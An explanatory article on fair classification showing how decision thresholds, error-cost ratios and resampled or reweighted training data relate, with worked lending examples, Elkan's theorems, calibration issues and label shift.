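# Decision thresholds, error costs and resampled training data in fair classification: when they are equivalent

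## Scores, thresholds and the three places to intervene

A binary classifier is a rule that uses the information available about each case to label it positive or negative. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to help decide which defendants to detain before trial. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how these rules treat different groups of people and how to change a rule whose results differ too much between groups.

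An engineer can change a classifier's decisions in three basic ways: move the score at which it gives a positive answer, train it with different penalties for its two kinds of error, or change how often each kind of example appears in the training data. In theory, under ideal conditions, all three lead to the same decisions, although the law may treat them differently.

### A lender who predicts repayment

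A lender must accept or refuse loan applications. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, describe this problem with three quantities. The features X are ordinary facts about the applicant, such as income and education. The protected attribute A is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups across which the lender wants to be fair. The label Y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if they default, and the lender knows it only for past loans.

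The class probability η(x) is the true probability that an applicant with features x would repay. Within group a, it is η_a(x) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x). A score is an estimate of this probability, or another number meant to rise with it, such as a credit score. The classifier uses the features, and perhaps the group, to make a decision Ŷ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. It usually does this with a decision threshold, the class probability above which the lender accepts.

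The lender can make two kinds of error: lending to someone who defaults (a false positive) and refusing someone who would have repaid (a false negative). The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get one.

Suppose first that the lender just wants to make as few mistakes as possible. For an applicant with η(x) = 0.7, acceptance is a mistake with probability 0.3 and refusal with probability 0.7, so the lender should accept. In general acceptance goes wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and refusal with probability η(x), and acceptance is the safer choice exactly when η(x) is above 1/2. The overall error rate is an average over applicants, and nothing ties the decision on one kind of applicant to the decision on another, so the best choice at each x gives the best rule overall. In symbols, with f(x)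 = 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal,

P(Ŷ ≠ Y) = E[η(X)] + E[f(X)(1 − 2η(X))].

The first term is the error rate of a lender who refuses everyone. Each acceptance adds 1 − 2η(x), which lowers the total only if η(x) exceeds 1/2.

A small example shows the same thing. Suppose 300 applicants fall into three bands of 100, with class probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A lender who refuses everyone should expect 180 mistakes. Accepting only the top band reduces this to 100, and accepting the top two reduces it to 80. Accepting everyone raises it to 120.

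The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest possible risk when the true probabilities are known. For plain accuracy, it is the rule just derived, and either decision is equally good when η(x) is exactly 1/2. If the lender may also use the protected attribute, η_a(x) replaces η(x) and the threshold stays at 1/2 in every group. Real lenders don't know η, so they estimate it with a model trained on past loans. Much of what follows depends on the difference between η and this estimate.

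Real lenders also do not weigh the two mistakes equally. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers a lender who uses a credit score of 620, the common cut-off for prime-rate loans. At that score, 18% of people default on at least one account. If lending breaks even at this score, a false positive costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative, and the right threshold is 0.82.

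### Four measures of fairness

Each of the four measures below requires some rate to be equal across groups. Let A = 1 stand for women and A = 0 for men.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of acceptance: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0). For example, the lender accepts 40% of women and 40% of men.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1). Of the women who would repay, 80% get a loan, and so do 80% of the men who would repay.
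- Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0). Of those who would default, 10% get a loan in either group.
- Equalized odds requires both of the last two equalities at once: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1. The rates are 80% for repayers and 10% for defaulters, whatever their sex.

Predictive equality matters more where a positive decision does harm than in lending, where it may seem an odd goal because it concerns loans to people who will not repay them. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied pretrial detention in Broward County, Florida, where a false positive is a defendant whom the court detains but who would not have gone on to commit a violent crime.

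The measures can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men would repay, and the lender accepts 90% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. Equalized odds holds, but the lender accepts 54 + 12 = 66 women and 36 + 18 = 54 men, so demographic parity fails by 12 percentage points.

Hardt and colleagues use cases of this kind to argue against demographic parity. When repayment rates differ between groups, it rules out even a perfect predictor, one that accepts all the repayers and nobody else. It also permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. Equal opportunity always allows the perfect predictor, but it depends on the labels, and Hardt and colleagues concede that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased. Demographic parity does not use Y, so it avoids that problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues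 point out that a single threshold for everyone generally violates these measures but satisfies another ordinary idea of equality, that the same standard should apply to each person.

The choice of constraint has a large effect on the lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, to compute the 0.82 lender's profit under each constraint as a share of the most it could earn with a separate threshold for each group. One common threshold gave 99.3%, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the scores predicted default less well for some groups, and the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults were hardest to predict.

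Because requiring exact equality can reduce accuracy so much, researchers often allow the disparity, meaning the difference between the two groups' rates, to be as large as some level δ. The fair Bayes-optimal classifier is then the most accurate rule whose disparity is at most δ.

### Before, during and after training

Researchers sort fairness methods by the stage at which they apply. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective, and post-processing changes the finished model's decisions. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes an open-source toolkit of such methods, bases the choice among them on what the user is allowed to change. A user who may change the training data can use pre-processing, and one who may change the learning procedure can use in-processing. A user who has only a finished model and cannot look inside it can use only post-processing.

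For the lender, pre-processing might mean duplicating the records of some past loans and discarding others before training. The lender needs the group and label of each past loan and must retrain the model, but can keep the same training software. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers this independence from the model the main advantage of pre-processing. By contrast, *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) rates pre-processing as the most laborious of the three, because it tends to require a very detailed understanding of the features. The two papers are probably referring to different methods, since editing the features requires that understanding but resampling mainly requires counting the loans in each group with each label.

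In-processing requires control of the training code and some skill in optimisation. The usual approach adds a penalty for disparity to the training objective. Zeng and colleagues point out that fairness measures are often non-convex or non-differentiable in the model's parameters, which makes large-scale training hard. Even so, *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) found support for in-processing in about half of the active tools it examined, slightly more than for pre-processing.

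Post-processing needs no retraining. The lender needs a sample that records score, group and outcome together to set the thresholds, and then only each new applicant's score and group to apply them. Needing the group is a heavy requirement, because the lender must know and use the applicant's sex or race when making each decision. With pre- or in-processing, the lender can limit its use of the protected attribute to training, although the best rule that doesn't use the attribute at decision time generally differs from the best rule that does.

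Ferrara also reports that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and that post-processing often damages the model's quality. If the three routes can all reach the same optimal rule, none has an advantage in principle, and any difference in practice must come from imperfect estimates, limited models or the details of a particular method.

### The claim and its two readings

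The claim that the routes are equivalent has three links.

1. A threshold corresponds to a cost ratio. Accepting above 0.82 is the best policy for a lender who loses 82/18 times as much on a false positive as on a false negative.
2. A cost ratio corresponds to a set of training proportions. The same lender could count both errors equally and give each defaulted loan 82/18 times its usual weight in the training data, a special case of a formula that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved.
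3. A fairness constraint corresponds to a set of group thresholds. The most accurate rule under demographic parity, for example, accepts women above one class probability and men above another.

The fairness constraint determines a threshold for each group, the threshold determines the group's cost ratio, and the cost ratio determines how heavily the group's repaid and defaulted loans should count in training. If the threshold for women is 0.6, a false positive among women should cost 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as a false negative. Alternatively, each defaulted loan to a woman should count 1.5 times in training.

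"Equivalent" can mean two things here. The first is that the decision rules coincide when the true class probabilities are known. This is a theorem, but it requires certain conditions. The lender must be free to choose any rule, not just those that some family of models can express. Resampling must not change the distribution of features within each group-label cell (women who repaid, women who defaulted, and the same for men). For the simple version, with one threshold per group, the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding. The chance that an applicant falls exactly on a threshold must also be zero, or else the lender may have to decide some cases at random.

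Equivalence can also mean that a model a lender trains on resampled loans makes the same decisions as one trained on the original loans with its threshold moved. This often fails. Elkan gave a reason to doubt it in the same paper as the proof, arguing that changing the balance of the training data has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Elkan advised training on the data as given and then making decisions from the estimated probabilities.

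Hardt and colleagues proved that, for suitably bounded losses, post-processing an estimated score can produce an equalized-odds rule whose expected loss is within 2√2·d of the lowest that any equalized-odds rule can achieve. Here d is the largest difference, over all thresholds and all four combinations of group and label, between the share of cases whose estimated score is above the threshold and the share whose true class probability is above it. So a good score gives a nearly optimal fair rule. The bound does not show that a model trained on resampled data would produce the same rule.

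### A short history

These links were established at different times. Breiman and co-authors used a special case of the resampling formula in their 1984 book on decision trees. Therneau and Atkinson (1997), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, the manual for a widely used tree-fitting program, present altering the class priors (the assumed frequency of each class) as a way to build unequal losses into a tree. Rebalancing was common by 2001, but according to Elkan nobody had published the general formula for doing it correctly. Quantitative definitions of fairness have a separate origin, which Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace back more than half a century to educational and employment testing. Some of the early definitions they found are identical to ones now used in machine learning. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy brought demographic parity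 into classifier training in 2009, and Hardt and colleagues added equalized odds and equal opportunity in 2016. In 2017 Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rules under statistical parity and predictive equality are group thresholds, but didn't give a formula for the thresholds. Menon and Williamson connected fairness constraints to cost-sensitive risk in 2018. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues gave explicit thresholds, along with a resampling scheme and a cost-sensitive objective that lead to the same optimal rule. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the cost-sensitive version to several protected attributes at once.

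## From a threshold to a cost ratio

A lender who breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.82 has put a relative price on the two kinds of error. The same holds for any threshold, and the link is easiest to state with a single number c between 0 and 1. A false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. Decisions depend only on the ratio of the two costs, so a lender who counts in dollars can rescale them to add up to 1. The cost-sensitive risk of a classifier f is its expected cost per case:

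R_c(f) = c·P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0) + (1 − c)·P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1).

When c is 1/2, this is half the error rate. Anyone who chooses a model for its accuracy therefore treats the two errors as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in criminal sentencing, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including FAccT, which specialises in fairness.

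### The best rule for a given cost, and the reverse

The argument is the same as for plain accuracy, except that each mistake now has a cost. For an applicant with features x, accepting has an expected cost of c(1 − η(x)) and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − c)η(x). Accepting is cheaper when

c − cη(x) < η(x) − cη(x),

and cancelling the common term leaves η(x) > c. The lender should accept above c and refuse below it, and at exactly c the two decisions cost the same. Averaging over all applicants gives

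R_c(f) = (1 − c)P(Y = 1) + E[f(X)(c − η(X))].

As in the formula for the error rate, the first term is the cost of refusing everyone. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) and *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both base their accounts of fair classification on the rule of accepting above c. This rule assumes that the lender cares only about expected cost. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes that assumption explicit by deriving threshold rules for a risk-neutral decision maker.

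Conversely, suppose a lender uses a threshold t strictly between 0 and 1. That rule is optimal if c = t, meaning a false positive costs t/(1 − t) times as much as a false negative. If c has any other value, the lender makes the wrong decision for every applicant whose class probability lies between c and t, and each such decision adds |η(x) − c| to the total cost. The ratio t/(1 − t) rises steadily from zero towards infinity as t goes from 0 to 1, so each positive ratio corresponds to exactly one threshold. The argument excludes the endpoints because one kind of error has no cost there.

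We can work out from a decision-maker's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) give the example of a doctor who treats patients whose risk of disease exceeds 5%. The doctor must think that treating a sick patient does 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm.

### Four costs, one free number

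So far correct decisions have cost nothing. In general all four outcomes can have a cost, which may be negative if the outcome is a gain. Write C_ij for the cost of predicting i when the truth is j:

| | Would default (Y = 0) | Would repay (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (predict 0) | C00 | C01 |
| Accept (predict 1) | C10 | C11 |

With η short for η(x), accepting costs (1 − η)C10 + ηC11 on average and refusing costs (1 − η)C00 + ηC01. Accepting is at least as cheap when

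(1 − η)(C10 − C00) ≤ η(C01 − C11).

If both differences are positive, solving for η gives the threshold:

c = (C10 − C00) / (C10 − C00 + C01 − C11).

The formula contains only the two differences, each the extra cost of getting one kind of applicant wrong. Adding a constant to a column of the matrix therefore changes no decision, as Ling and Sheng (2008) observe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. For example, a charge for every defaulter, accepted or not, is a fixed cost, because the lender can't affect how many applicants would default. Subtracting C00 from the first column and C11 from the second leaves two numbers, and choosing the unit of money so that one of them equals 1 leaves a single number. Elkan instead adds one constant to all four cells and changes the unit, which leaves two free numbers, but the threshold formula still depends on a single quantity.

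Costs for correct decisions are common in medicine. Rothblum and Yona quote a colorectal cancer example in which a missed cancer costs 100, treating a healthy person costs 1, treating a sick person costs 11 and leaving a healthy person alone costs nothing. The threshold is 1/(1 + (100 − 11)), or about 1.1%. In an older case, which Flores and colleagues trace to Ångström in 1922, a precaution costs C whether or not a bad event happens, and the event causes a loss L if the precaution wasn't taken. Here C10 = C11 = C, C01 = L and C00 = 0, so the formula reduces to C/L. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth taking when the probability of the event is above 0.1.

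Elkan calls a matrix reasonable if an error always costs more than the correct decision on the same kind of case, so that C10 > C00 and C01 > C11. If only the first condition fails, accepting is at least as good as refusing whatever the truth, so the best policy is to accept everyone. If only the second fails, the best policy is to refuse everyone. Elkan describes both situations as one row of the matrix dominating the other, meaning that one prediction never costs less than the alternative and so never needs to be made. Elkan leaves the case where both conditions fail to the reader. If C10 − C00 and C01 − C11 are both negative, dividing by their sum reverses the inequality, and the best rule accepts the applicants *least* likely to repay. Such a matrix probably has its labels or signs reversed.

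### The German credit matrix

The German credit dataset, which the Statlog project published in the 1990s, comes with a cost matrix that Elkan considers economically incoherent:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |
| Accept | 5 | 0 |

Elkan objects to the top row. When a bank refuses a loan, its cash flow is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries should be equal. The 1 stands for the profit the bank gave up, but its baseline differs from that of the 5, which stands for lost principal. Elkan shows the inconsistency with two sets of four customers. The first has one customer for each cell of the matrix, and the bank loses 5 and earns 1, ending up 4 worse off. In the second, all four customers borrow and repay, and the bank ends up 4 better off. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference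 of 6.

A consistent version would put 0 in both cells of the top row, 5 for accepting a defaulter and −1 for accepting a repayer. Its threshold is 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6. The published matrix has the same threshold, because it differs from the consistent one only by adding 1 to the repayers' column. Elkan's two sets of customers give different results because one contains two repayers and the other contains four. Elkan's objection to the accounting is correct, but it doesn't change who should get a loan in any fixed pool of applicants. The error matters when someone compares total costs between pools with different numbers of repayers, such as two groups with different repayment rates. Refusing everybody would then seem to cost the bank more in the group that repays more often, although the bank earns nothing from either group. The published matrix is still in use, and a tutorial for the software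 package mlr prints it with a note of Elkan's objection.

### Three bands of applicants

Suppose 300 applicants fall into three bands of 100, with class probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 2, so c = 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The lender should expect 20, 40 and 80 repayers in the three bands, and these are the results of each policy:

| Lender accepts | False positives | False negatives | Errors | Cost |
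|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Top band | 20 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Top two bands | 80 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Everyone | 160 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

Accepting the top two bands has the lowest total cost, consistent with the rule, because the middle band's 0.4 is above the threshold of 1/3 and the bottom band's 0.2 is below it. Accepting the middle band adds 60 false positives, which cost 60, and removes 40 false negatives, which cost 80. The lowest-cost policy therefore makes 20 more mistakes than the most accurate one.

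Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 would give the same decisions here. Someone who saw only the decisions could conclude that a false negative costs between 1.5 and 4 times as much as a false positive, but not that it costs exactly twice as much. The decisions identify a single cost ratio only if some applicants have class probabilities just above the threshold and others just below it.

### Scores that are not true probabilities

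The derivation used the true η(x), but a lender has only a score. If the score is calibrated, so that a share s of the applicants with score s repay, then c is still the best threshold. Flores and colleagues prove this by differentiating the risk with respect to the threshold. At the best threshold, the marginal applicant repays with probability c, and calibration means that this applicant's score is also c. But c is only the best threshold for that score, and the resulting decisions can still be worse than those based on η(x). For example, a model that gives all 300 applicants the average repayment rate, 0.47, is calibrated, but with a threshold of 1/3 it accepts everyone, at a cost of 160 instead of 120.

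If the score is miscalibrated, c can be the wrong threshold even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a model scores the three bands 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, each 0.1 too low. A threshold of 1/3 now admits only the top band, and the cost rises to 140. A model that scores them 0.35, 0.55 and 0.9 admits everyone, at a cost of 160. Both models rank the bands correctly, so a different threshold (0.2 for the first model, 0.45 for the second) brings the cost back to 120. Ling and Sheng describe empirical thresholding, which finds such a threshold by trying many in cross-validation and needs only an accurate ranking. According to Flores and colleagues, this amounts to recalibrating the model and then using c. Changing the threshold can't repair a bad ranking. If a model gives the 0.2 band higher scores than the 0.4 band, no threshold brings the cost below 140.

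This happens in practice. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of course slides, uses the German credit data with costs of 3 and 1, for which the theoretical threshold is 3/4. For scores from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the threshold with the lowest cost in cross-validation was substantially different. Rothblum and Yona cite a British study of the Framingham score, which predicts cardiovascular disease. The score overestimated the risk for both men and women, and at treatment thresholds of about 20% and above, using it was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

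The damage can be much larger when one error costs far more than the other. Suppose a default costs a lender 99 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, so that c = 0.99, and a model gives every applicant a score of 1 when the true probability of repayment is 0.95. The lender accepts everyone and loses 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 per applicant, whereas refusing everyone would have cost 0.95. Rothblum and Yona use a similar case to show that a small calibration error can cause a large loss, and they derive the threshold that minimises the worst possible loss. If every score may be wrong by up to α, this threshold is c when c lies between α and 1 − α. Otherwise, it moves from c towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. For α = 0.1, a threshold of 0.07 becomes 0.04.

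They tested a related version, based on average calibration error, on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury. Their model was much less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a shortage of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it on those patients was worse than not using it. Allowing for an average error of 0.2 effectively removed the harm. But with plenty of training data, allowing for that much error made decisions worse overall.

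### Costs that vary from case to case

A single c also requires that an error costs the same for every applicant. Elkan's counterexample is a bank that approves or refuses credit card transactions. Approving a fraudulent transaction of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Putting these values into the formula, the bank should approve when the probability that the transaction is legitimate exceeds

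(20 + x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The threshold is about 0.60 for a $10 purchase and 0.96 for a $1,000 purchase. Any single threshold would be too strict for small purchases or too lenient for large ones. The argument still works for each case, but c is now a function of x. If the costs depend only on an applicant's group, there is one threshold per group.

The bank knows the size of a transaction when it decides, but a lender may not know how much it would lose on a default, and must then predict the loss as well as the probability of default. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, warn that the two are not independent in general. If the riskiest borrowers also default on the largest sums, the average past loss underestimates the loss on their loans, and a threshold based on it will approve too many of them.

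A lender may be unsure what the costs are, even when they are the same for everyone. Flores and colleagues recommend comparing models by their average cost over a plausible range of c. A lender who believes a default costs between 3 and 6 times as much as a lost repayer would average over values of c from 0.75 to 0.86.

### Quotas

The derivation also treats each applicant separately, which is impossible under a quota. Suppose the lender in the three-band example has money for only 150 loans. It should accept the whole top band and 50 people from the middle band, at an expected cost of 130. If the cost of a false negative rises from 2 to 10, c falls to 1/11 and the lender would like to accept everyone, but it can still make only 150 loans. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) gives the general rule that, when positive decisions are limited, the working threshold is the higher of c and the score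 at which capacity runs out. Once the quota binds, lowering c further has no effect. The cost ratio can then no longer be inferred from the threshold, because a lender who stops at 0.4 for lack of money could have any c up to 0.4.

Some performance measures make the decision on one applicant depend on the other applicants, even without a quota. One is the balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Menon and Williamson note that it is a rescaled cost-sensitive risk with c equal to the share of positives in the population. In the example that share is 140/300, or 0.47, so the lender accepts only the top band. If another 300 people with a class probability of 0.2 apply, the share falls to 1/3 and the lender starts accepting the middle band, even though nothing about those applicants has changed.

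## From a cost ratio to a resampled training set

Many training programs have no setting for error costs. They minimize the number of errors, which amounts to using a threshold of 1/2. A lender whose threshold is 1/3 can still get the right decisions from such a program by changing its training data.

### Errors in a reweighted population

Start with the whole population rather than a sample. Multiply the frequency of every case that would default by c, and the frequency of every case that would repay by 1 − c. The frequencies no longer add up to 1, so divide them all by their new total,

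Z = c·P(Y = 0) + (1 − c)·P(Y = 1).

Call the resulting population Q. A classifier f makes errors in Q at the rate

Q(Ŷ ≠ Y) = [c·P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0) + (1 − c)·P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1)] / Z = R_c(f) / Z.

Because Z does not depend on f, the cost-sensitive risk in the original population is a constant times the unweighted error rate in Q. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower cost-sensitive risk in the original population therefore has the lower error rate in Q.

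The lender has 140 repayers, 160 defaulters and c = 1/3. Defaulters get half the weight of repayers, so each counts as half a person and the weighted population is 80 + 140 = 220. Accepting the top two bands produces 80 false positives and 20 false negatives, or 40 + 20 = 60 weighted errors. Accepting only the top band produces 70, accepting everyone 80, and accepting nobody 140. These totals are half the costs of the same four policies in the original population (120, 140, 160 and 280).

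The identity holds for every classifier, including bad ones. A lender limited to a simple rule, such as a three-question scorecard, can therefore find the scorecard with the lowest error cost by finding the one with the fewest errors in Q. Moving the threshold on a scorecard built for accuracy may not achieve that lowest cost, because the scorecard may rank applicants badly around the threshold the lender needs.

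Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, gave a more general version, which they called a folk theorem. Each case has its own weight w, which is how much more a wrong decision on it costs than the right one. If a new population is made by reweighting the old one in proportion to w, any classifier's expected cost in the old population equals its error rate in the new one times the old population's average w, plus a fixed amount for costs that even correct decisions incur. The lender's result is the special case in which w is c for every defaulter and 1 − c for every repayer.

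The general version also covers costs that vary from case to case. For Elkan's credit card bank, approving a fraudulent $1,000 transaction costs $1,020 more than refusing it, and refusing a legitimate $1,000 transaction costs $40 more than approving it. Weighting fraudulent cases by 1,020 and legitimate cases by 40 reproduces the threshold of 0.96 for transactions of that size, since 1,020/(1,020 + 40) is 0.96.

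### Elkan's two theorems

Elkan states the result as a recipe for training data. The derivation is shortest in odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). In this form Bayes' rule is

η(x)/(1 − η(x)) = [P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0)] · [P(x | Y = 1)/P(x | Y = 0)].

The first factor is the odds of repayment in the population as a whole. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how common the features x are among repayers and among defaulters. If the lender multiplies the number of negatives by k and keeps the same mix of features among them, the first factor is divided by k and the second does not change, so every applicant's odds are divided by k.

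Let p0 be the learner's own threshold and p* the one the lender wants. The learner accepts when the new odds exceed p0/(1 − p0), which happens when the old odds exceed k·p0/(1 − p0). Setting this equal to p*/(1 − p*) and solving for k gives Elkan's Theorem 1: multiply the number of negative examples by

k = [p*/(1 − p*)] · [(1 − p0)/p0].

If the learner's threshold is 1/2, the second factor is 1, so k is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative.

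Theorem 2 answers a related question. Suppose an applicant's probability is p when the base rate, the share of positives in the population, is b. If the base rate moves to b', the applicant's odds are multiplied by [b'/(1 − b')]·[(1 − b)/b]. Converting back to a probability gives

p' = b'(p − pb) / (b − pb + b'p − bb').

Elkan stresses that this result applies to true probabilities, however they are estimated. It also lets a lender who doesn't yet know the base rate among future applicants train on equal numbers of repayers and defaulters and convert the scores later.

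In the running example p* is 1/3 and p0 is 1/2, so k is 1/2 and the lender should halve the weight of the defaulters:

| Band | Repayers | Defaulters | Probability | Defaulters at half weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 40 | 20/60 = 1/3 |
| Middle | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 30 | 40/70 = 4/7 |
| Top | 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 10 | 80/90 = 8/9 |
| All | 140 | 160 | 140/300 | 80 | 140/220 |

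A threshold of 1/2 on the new probabilities accepts the top two bands, just as 1/3 did on the old ones. The base rate has risen from 0.47 to 0.64. Putting both base rates and p = 0.4 into Theorem 2 gives 4/7 again.

The factor is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Doubling the defaulters instead of halving them would produce a threshold of 2/3, and the lender would turn away applicants in the middle band.

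Many people also make the two classes equal in size by habit, without thinking about costs. This makes k the ratio of positives to negatives, so by Theorem 1 the effective threshold on the original probabilities is the base rate, which is also the threshold that minimises the balanced error. In the example this raises the cost from 120 to 140. If 2% of patients have a disease, balancing the classes and keeping a threshold of 1/2 means treating a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be right, but it is a medical judgement that can't be settled from the data.

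### What has to stay the same

Halving the number of defaulters produces label shift, which means that the share of each label changes but the distribution of features within each label does not. The distribution of features in the whole population does change, with the top band growing from 33% to 41% of the total, but half of the defaulters are in the bottom band both before and after. Both theorems require the distribution within each label to stay the same because they treat the likelihood ratio as fixed.

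Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, state the condition in terms of selection. Whether a row stays in the training set may depend on its label, but not on its features once the label is known. Suppose the lender needs to remove 80 defaulters and removes the 80 in the bottom band. The base rate is 140/220, as intended, but the bottom band now contains only repayers, so its probability is 1, while the other bands remain at 0.4 and 0.8. A threshold of 1/2 accepts the bottom and top bands and refuses the middle one, at a cost of 180, which is worse than lending to everyone. Selection needn't be random to be safe, and removing exactly half the defaulters in each band would work well. Elkan warns about non-random choices that are correlated with some property of the examples.

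SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, breaks the condition because it changes the distribution of features in the rarer class. It takes an example from that class, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class (usually from the closest five), and creates a new example at a random point on the line between them. As a result, the odds do not change by the same factor k for every example. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) warns that interpolating between categories or between constrained laboratory values can create patients who could not exist.

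A variant of SMOTE also deletes every example whose neighbours mostly have the other label. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tried it on simulated data in which the classes were already balanced apart from chance, so the base rate needed almost no correction. It still made the predicted probabilities less accurate for three of their six learning methods, because deleting doubtful cases near the boundary makes the classes look easier to separate than they are.

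### When the population changes too

A lender who resamples causes a label shift in training and knows its exact size. The base rate may also change between training and use, for example in a recession. Let b_train be the base rate in the training data after any resampling, and b_use the base rate among the people the lender will score. By the same argument as before, the right threshold t on the model's score satisfies

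t/(1 − t) = [c/(1 − c)] · [b_train/(1 − b_train)] · [(1 − b_use)/b_use].

With c = 1/3, training odds of 140/80 and population odds of 140/160, the right-hand side is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. If a recession doubles the number of defaulters who apply, with the same mix of features as before, the population odds fall to 140/320, the right-hand side becomes 2, and the threshold rises to 2/3. The lender can keep the old model and accept only the top band. This is correct because the true probabilities in the three bands are now 1/9, 1/4 and 2/3, and only the last exceeds c.

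A change in the base rate outside the lender's control is not always label shift. In the balanced-error example, the 300 extra applicants lower the base rate to 1/3 without changing anyone's probability of repaying, so the best decisions stay the same. Applying the formula would raise the threshold on the resampled score to 0.64 and needlessly exclude the middle band. Label shift is more plausible when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, than when the features come first, as income comes before repayment.

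The lender must count the costs only once. If the lender halves the weight of the defaulters and also applies a threshold of 1/3 to the new scores, the effective threshold on the original probabilities is 0.2, as if a false negative cost four times as much as a false positive instead of twice. The bottom band is then at the threshold, so a lender who accepts ties would lend to everyone. For the lender with a threshold of 0.82, correcting twice would raise the effective threshold to 0.95. The opposite mistake is to resample, convert the scores back to the original base rate, and still use a threshold of 1/2, which removes the adjustment for costs.

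### Weights, copies and deletions

With infinite data it doesn't matter how the lender changes the class proportions. With 300 past loans there are three ways to do it:

| Method | Rows | Distinct rows | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each defaulter a weight of 1/2 | 300 | 300 | 269 |
| Include each repayer twice | 440 | 300 | 269 |
| Delete half the defaulters | 220 | 220 | 220 |

The effective size is the number of equally weighted rows that would estimate an average about as precisely. It is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 220²/180 for the first method. Deletion gives the smallest effective size, and the gap grows as the classes become more imbalanced. If a lender has 100 defaults among 10,000 loans and wants equal classes, deletion leaves 200 rows, while weighting gives an effective size of 396.

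Copies and weights give the same answer for a learner that minimises a sum of losses, since two copies of a row contribute the same loss as one row with a weight of 2. But software that treats the 440 rows as independent will report standard errors about 22% too small. If the lender copies rows before splitting the data for cross-validation, the model will be tested on some loans it was trained on. Copying also takes time. Maloof (2003), in *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal*, worked with 781 images of rooftops and 17,048 of other things. To make rooftops 90% of the data, Maloof would have had to include each rooftop image about 196 times.

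Weighting examples distorts the scores as much as copying them does. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that predicts patient deterioration, which happens in 4.4% of the time windows. Its designers rejected oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but they gave each event a weight of about 22, which in theory has the same effect as including each event 22 times. Unless a later step corrects the scores, a window with the average risk of 4.4% will get a score of about 50%.

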